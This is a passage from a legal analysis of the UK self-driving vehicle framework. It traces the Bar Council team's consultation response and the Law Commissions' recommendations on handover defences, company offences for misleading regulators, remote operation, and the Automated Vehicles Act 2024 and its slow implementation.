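The team also drew an analogy with the criminal law on intervening acts. In *R v Pagett* (1983), the court held that a later act by someone else relieves the first wrongdoer of responsibility only if it is sufficiently independent of what he did. The team argued that, by the same reasoning, poor driving by the person who takes over need not absolve the system. This is a good reason to keep investigating the system, but it gives the driver little protection, because both can be responsible for the same crash. The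 team acknowledged that responsibility can be shared in this way among a chain of bad human drivers.

Of 71 respondents, 54 agreed with the original test and three disagreed, but several of the others shared the team's concern. The Faculty of Advocates warned that even a remote possibility of avoiding the offence would defeat the defence. Milligan suggested asking whether it was "reasonably practicable" to avoid the offence, a test that criminal courts already use in health and safety cases. Insurers worried instead that dishonest drivers would blame the system unless the car kept enough data to disprove their claims.

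The Law Commissions changed the test. Under recommendation 47, a person has a defence to any driving offence committed immediately after a handover if her driving met the standard reasonably expected of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances. This is close to the team's alternative, but it keeps the separate defence, so it also covers the one-way street.

The Law Commissions' reasons for widening the defence are unusually direct evidence that the response had some influence on that decision. The Commissions quoted the team's passage on the range of human skill, followed by an example from Connected Places Catapult, a transport innovation centre, of a driver who looks up to find a collision imminent, and found "these arguments convincing". However, they credited others for the new wording. Burges Salmon, the motor manufacturers' society and the developer Five AI had asked for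 a reference to all the circumstances, and the Faculty of Advocates, Milligan and several others had asked for an element of reasonableness.

Section 47(3) of the 2024 Act achieves a similar result by extending the immunity. A person who has taken over commits no offence if the act results from something the vehicle did while she was the user-in-charge, unless it also results from her own substandard driving afterwards. In the example, the car made the wrong turn, so she is protected if driving the further 40 metres was reasonable. She must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time, but section 51 does not expressly require her to prove that she then drove well.

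Section 48 removes the immunity for acts after a transition period has ended, and makes no express exception for someone who took over in time. If a user-in-charge takes over when the alarm sounds and the collision happens a second after the deadline, she may have lost the protection of section 47(3). She could still defend a charge of careless driving in the usual way, but would be more exposed to an offence that requires no carelessness. Parliament may have expected this to be rare, because section 7 is meant to ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally throughout the transition period.

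The Bar Council team also asked whether the decision to take over is itself "driving". The team thought it would be strange if it were not, at least once the person had pressed the button, but argued that the law should not punish the decision as bad driving, at least in the early years. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had a similar concern, that fear of prosecution might discourage people from correcting the system's mistakes. Highways England, which ran the motorways, saw the opposite risk, that someone who had not been watching might take over needlessly and make matters worse.

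The Law Commissions dealt with needless interventions mainly by recommending design safeguards against taking over unwittingly. Neither recommendation 47 nor the 2024 Act separately protects a user-in-charge's decision to take over. Under section 47(3), only her conduct after she stops being the user-in-charge counts, which may sometimes protect the decision as well. But if the system was driving safely and she grabbed the wheel, the crash might not result from anything the vehicle had done. A court could then treat her decision and her first turn of the wheel as a single piece of bad driving.

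### The duties she keeps

The team agreed in a single line that the user-in-charge should be responsible for insurance, roadworthiness, safety-critical software updates, parking, reporting accidents and children's seatbelts. Of the 75 respondents, 47 accepted the whole list and 16 accepted parts of it. Transport for London doubted that someone who hires a car for an hour could be responsible for its software. The Law Commissions kept the list, added loading and the choice of route, including tolls, and recommended a power to change it. They also wanted an initial ban on the user-in-charge sleeping or using a handheld phone, but would allow them to watch a film on a built-in screen that cuts out when the alarm sounds.

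The Bar Council team wanted the new offences for users-in-charge who are unfit to drive to separate impairment through drink or drugs from being over the legal limit, as existing law does. The final report lists them separately. The team also wanted passengers who let a car carry them with nobody in the driving seat to be guilty only if they knew that the car had no user-in-charge, but the Law Commissions thought it enough that they ought to have known.

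Under section 49 of the 2024 Act, existing traffic laws generally apply to the user-in-charge as if she were driving, subject to her immunity. That immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or where the car is parked once she has chosen to leave it. The Act also creates an offence of using an automated vehicle in an obviously dangerous state, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if someone dies. The Law Commissions had recommended a separate offence because a driver who sets off with a badly secured load can currently be convicted of dangerous driving. They wanted to be able to tell users-in-charge plainly that they could not be prosecuted for dangerous driving while the car was driving itself.

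## Companies and vehicles with no user-in-charge: from the 2021 response to today's rules

Under the Law Commissions' scheme, if a car runs a red light while driving itself, the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) will be responsible instead of the person in the driving seat. If the vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator takes on some of the duties. The Bar Council team accepted most of the plan for companies, but had much deeper doubts about vehicles that people control or assist from a distance.

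### What the company takes on

Several companies may develop a self-driving vehicle together, but the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission wanted a single registered ASDE that regulators could turn to when something went wrong. The ASDE must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations, though a start-up might show this with insurance instead of cash. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe for a particular use.

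Its duties last as long as the vehicle does. It has to keep the vehicle driving safely and legally, which may mean updating the software when road rules change. It must also explain the system's limits to users and give data to insurers and investigators.

The Bar Council team took one line to agree to registration. It thought the power to make companies communicate clearly was particularly important, because misunderstandings about these systems are widespread. It also questioned giving companies only 14 days to appeal against a refusal, because the issues were likely to be complex. The Law Commissions settled on 12 weeks.

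Under the proposal, if a speed camera catches a car doing 37 miles an hour in a 30 zone, the police write to the registered keeper. If the keeper sends data showing that the car was driving itself, the police pass the case to a regulator. The regulator investigates and chooses a sanction for the company, rather than simply sending it a motorist's fine. The sanctions range from a warning or a financial penalty to withdrawal of the vehicle's authorisation. The regulator can also order the company to fix the problem or compensate people, such as bus passengers delayed because its cars keep straying into bus lanes. Of the 68 respondents, 58 supported the whole range of sanctions.

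The range included recommending a restorative conference, where a company might meet the relatives of someone who had died and discuss improvements. The Bar Council team supported the range but was uneasy about this option. It did not think the public would "relish" seeing senior managers who had cut corners to save money, and who bore some remote responsibility for a death, avoid prosecution by attending such a meeting.

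The Law Commissions kept the conference and relied on new criminal offences for serious wrongdoing. But those offences punish companies for misleading the regulator, so a manager who approves an inadequate testing programme and describes it honestly in the safety case commits none of them. The regulator can refuse to authorise the vehicle, and older offences such as gross negligence manslaughter remain available if somebody dies. Even so, the Law Commissions meant the new offences to reduce reliance on the older ones, so the team had reason to worry about this kind of manager.

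The team also wanted one body to approve vehicles and monitor them afterwards. The field had few specialists, so it made sense to keep them together. The two jobs were also hard to separate, because a car's safety would depend on software updates after its approval. Of the 63 respondents, 29 preferred separate bodies and 15 preferred a single one. The National Engineering Policy Centre feared that the pressures of approving vehicles would compromise safety work. A single body might also have to investigate its own mistake in approving a dangerous car.

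The Law Commissions quoted the team's argument but left the choice to ministers. At present, the Vehicle Certification Agency approves vehicles and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency monitors them. Both use powers that belong to the Secretary of State, who can reallocate the work between them. The team also warned that a regulator without money and staff would be "toothless", and that warning applies to either arrangement.

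### Lying to the regulator

Regulators will depend heavily on what companies tell them. A developer might hide poor test results, or install a device that makes the car behave better in tests than on the road. The third consultation paper proposed four offences to deter this. Offence A covered false or missing safety information in an application for authorisation, and offence B covered the same in answers to a regulator's questions. A company could avoid conviction by proving due diligence, meaning it had taken proper care to prevent the offence.

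Under Offence C, directors and other senior officers could go to prison for up to two years if they agreed to the deception, knowingly ignored it or allowed it through neglect. Offence D was an aggravated version of the others for cases of death or serious injury. The Law Commissions compared it to causing death by dangerous driving, which then carried a sentence of up to 14 years. Of the 73 respondents, 49 agreed with the proposals and only the developer Oxbotica rejected them outright.

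Offence D applied only if the lie or omission related to an increased risk of a certain type of incident, an incident of that type occurred, and that incident caused the death or injury. The Law Commissions gave the example of a company that hides two test results, one involving a cyclist and the other a pedestrian, which suggest that its sensors work badly at night. If the same problem makes the car hit a tree in the dark and kills the people inside, the company should face the aggravated charge, even though neither test involved a tree.

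In that example the hidden problem causes the crash, but the three conditions do not require it to. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would have ten serious crashes at night per million journeys, and a concealed sensor fault adds two more. One of the twelve kills somebody, and nobody can tell whether the fault contributed. The odds are five to one that it did not, but a manager who knew about the concealment could still face the heavier penalty.

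The Bar Council team objected that the courts had already relaxed the rules on causation for fatal driving, and that the proposed offence went further. On the team's reading of *R v Wilson* (2018), bad driving can "cause" a death if it significantly increased the risk, even though the death might have happened anyway. The proposed offence did not require the increase to be significant.

The team considered a driver who is distracted by fiddling with the car radio. He will usually get penalty points and a modest fine, but if he happens to kill someone, he may go to prison for several years. The team saw a good argument that this difference is irrational, because he did the same thing in both cases. But it argued that if the law punishes people for results, their actions must have caused those results.

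Under ordinary causation, however, the lie could count as a cause of every later crash, including one at noon, because a regulator that had seen the bad results from the night tests might never have authorised the car. The Law Commissions thought it would be wrong to hold the company responsible for a death in daylight, and the condition about the type of incident prevents this. They could have kept that condition and also required the prosecution to prove that the concealed fault contributed to the crash.

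The team instead suggested that a company that had increased the risk should receive the severe punishment unless it could show that its deception had caused no harm, either because nothing bad had happened or because the causal link was too weak. The company could get "the benefit of good luck", but the burden of proof would be on it.

This is more lenient than offence D for a company that can explain its crash. If the data show that the sensors worked perfectly and a tyre burst, the company avoids the heavier penalty. In the invented example, it might even avoid that penalty by citing the five-to-one odds, if it only had to show what was probable and the court accepted statistics as proof.

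In other ways, the alternative is wider than the rule the team criticised. It applies to any type of incident, so the company that hid the night tests would also have to disprove a link with the death at noon. The severe penalty is the starting point even if nobody has been hurt. A company with thousands of cars on the road might have to account for every serious collision involving them. If the evidence is missing, the company loses, although the team described the causal ground between a misrepresentation and a death as "so broad and so murky". The team objected to punishing companies for deaths they probably did not cause, so it is odd that its alternative would punish them for deaths that nobody can explain. The team also wrote only of the company having to prove its luck, and did not say whether managers, who unlike companies can go to prison, would have to do the same.

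The Law Commissions kept the three conditions in what became offence F. They reported that the Bar Council would prefer to reflect the outcome in sentencing, which is a loose account of what the team had written, and they did not discuss the team's idea of reversing the burden of proof. They wanted the death to be part of the charge so that the victim would be central to the trial. Without such an offence, they expected pressure to prosecute for manslaughter, where the law is less certain. They said their causation test provided "adequate certainty", which answered the motor manufacturers' society's objection that the test was unclear, but not the team's objection that it was too wide.

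The Law Commissions changed the proposed rules for managers much more. Most senior managers would be guilty only if they knew of the deception or deliberately ignored it, so neglect would no longer be enough. But one nominated person would have to sign the safety case, and would share the company's guilt unless he or she could prove due diligence. The offences would also apply to operators of vehicles with no user-in-charge.

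The team had wanted criminal penalties for companies that presented safety information unclearly, for example by burying crucial tests in thousands of pages. Of the 67 respondents, 50 supported a duty to present it clearly. The Law Commissions decided against making unclear presentation a crime. They thought it would be too easy to say after an accident that the company should have given more prominence to the one problem that occurred than to the hundred that did not.

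The team reviewed the existing offences for tampering with the networks and beacons that automated vehicles may rely on. It found that they might not cover all interference with intangible networks and data, and supported a new offence. The Law Commissions cited its response for nearly the opposite view, that existing offences covered the issue, and recommended no change.

In the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Parliament adopted the basic structure of the company offences. Section 24 covers false or withheld information relevant to vehicle safety, and section 25 creates an aggravated offence where death or serious injury occurs.

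### Help from a control room

In their analysis of the responses, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission describe two routes to automation. Manufacturers can add features to cars that still have somebody in the driving seat, or companies can run vehicles without a driver in a limited area and gradually expand it. The driverless vehicles may still need human help. For example, one might stop because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. Someone in a control room looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the vehicle to carry on. With other vehicles, the person in the control room steers and brakes.

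In Question 37 of the third consultation paper, the Law Commissions asked about the limits of self-driving. They proposed that a vehicle should not count as self-driving if a person was steering and braking it remotely. It would count if the automated system was steering and braking, whatever other help people gave it remotely.

The Bar Council team did not think either half of this was "satisfactorily proven". Engineers and companies disagreed about how much control remote staff would have, and it was not yet clear which vehicles would become common. Small delivery robots were already operating, and full-sized passenger vehicles might follow. The team provisionally wanted separate rules for each category, including on which insurance scheme applied. It feared that extending the 2018 Act's definition of "driving itself" to cover all of them would complicate the definition for ordinary cars.

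Its doubts are less persuasive about the half of the proposal that covers a person steering and braking, because that person is driving, and no further experience with robots is needed to establish that. They are more persuasive about "all other forms of remote operation", a phrase that covered a great deal, including staff who watch the road constantly and are ready to step in. Vehicle size is a separate matter, since a delivery robot and a bus may need different safety rules even if both drive themselves in the same sense.

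Other respondents stressed that a remote assistant is not a driver. The company P3 Mobility added that a self-driving system must itself judge whether an instruction from the control room is safe and legal. The Law Commissions accepted this distinction and narrowed their proposal. They concluded that a vehicle is not driving itself if it relies entirely on remote staff to monitor the road and intervene in emergencies. Section 1 of the 2024 Act has a similar effect because its definition excludes vehicles monitored in this way.

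The Law Commissions recommended that the regulator write different duties into each operator's licence, rather than have a separate set of rules for each category. An operator running a parking service in a public car park might only have to oversee the vehicles, while the owners insured and maintained them. A company overseeing privately owned cars on the road might also have to install updates and check the brakes. This gives the team much of the variety it wanted, but with a single definition of self-driving.

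It does not cover vehicles that people drive entirely by remote control. The Law Commissions understood remote driving to be legal already, even from abroad, if the driver has a licence, proper control and a full view of the road. They urged the Department for Transport to consider extending operator licensing to remote driving.

### Who watches the operator

The Bar Council team, like 58 of the 74 respondents, agreed that every NUIC vehicle should have a licensed operator and that using one without an operator should be a crime.

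The team doubted that the crime would be enough, citing electric scooters as an example. Rental scooters became legal on British roads in July 2020, but private ones remained illegal. Their riders risked a £300 penalty and six points on their driving licences, yet private scooters were still common on urban commutes. An unlicensed NUIC vehicle could do far more harm. The team suggested regular checks that the owner still had a contract with an operator, perhaps as part of the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test.

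The comparison is good, but the MOT is a weak remedy. New cars do not need one for three years, and an owner could cancel the contract the day after the test. The Law Commissions recommended the criminal offence without the MOT check. They concentrated on operators, whose control rooms the regulator could inspect and whose licences it could suspend.

Those control rooms have their own problems. Video may arrive late, and people find it hard to judge distance on a flat screen. An operator might need few staff on a normal day and many more when a flash flood stops all its vehicles at once. An assistant could also make a fatal mistake, for instance by telling a vehicle to drive through a bag that turns out to contain concrete.

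German law requires the person supervising such vehicles to be a qualified engineer or technician. The Law Commissions preferred to regulate the organisation, which would have to explain its equipment, training and rest breaks in a safety case. The Bar Council team had supported safety cases for operators because a safety case could suit anything from a delivery pod to a snow plough. The Law Commissions did not recommend a new offence for individual assistants, since companies could use it to shift blame onto overworked staff.

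The team tentatively wanted the Traffic Commissioners, who license bus and lorry operators, to run the licensing scheme after special training. Of the 50 respondents, 17 favoured the Traffic Commissioners, but Wayve, a developer, questioned whether they had enough technical expertise. The Law Commissions gave the responsibility to the Secretary of State, who could share out the work. They thought the bodies dealing with ASDEs might be the best choice at first, and saw a case for combining the scheme with bus and lorry licensing later, when applications had become routine.

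When a passenger service has no driver, somebody must work out how to protect passengers from each other and how to help disabled passengers to the door. The Law Commissions thought it was too early for permanent rules, so they recommended temporary permits, lasting perhaps three years at most, that would exempt services from taxi, private hire and bus operator licensing. Taxi-like services would need consent from local licensing authorities, and permit holders would publish a yearly report on safety and accessibility. Part 5 of the 2024 Act provides for permits of this kind.

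### The slow start of the 2024 Act

The government replied to the final report in August 2022, and Glassbrook wrote about the reply on AEVlaw.com the following month. He published another article in November 2023, when the Bill came before Parliament, and a third in May 2024, the month the Bill received royal assent, on 20 May. Much of the Act only sets out a framework, so ministers still had to write the detailed rules and bring them into force. Glassbrook wrote about the subject again in April 2025.

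Two months later, the government decided to start with passenger services. It planned to allow small pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026, and expected the whole Act to be working in the second half of 2027. In December 2025 it issued a call for evidence on the remaining rules, and Glassbrook's next article followed in January 2026.

Starting with the pilots departs from what the Law Commissions had in mind. They were willing to let passengers travel in a vehicle not yet authorised, but only with a safety driver. For trials of NUIC vehicles, they accepted that the safety driver could be at a remote desk, monitoring the vehicle at all times.

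In December 2026, Part 1 of the 2024 Act was still not in force. It contains the rules on ASDEs and operator licensing, and the offences in sections 24 and 25. Until it takes effect, a passenger service cannot have an ASDE or a licensed NUIC operator, and the authorities have to rely on the conditions of the service's permit and on older law.
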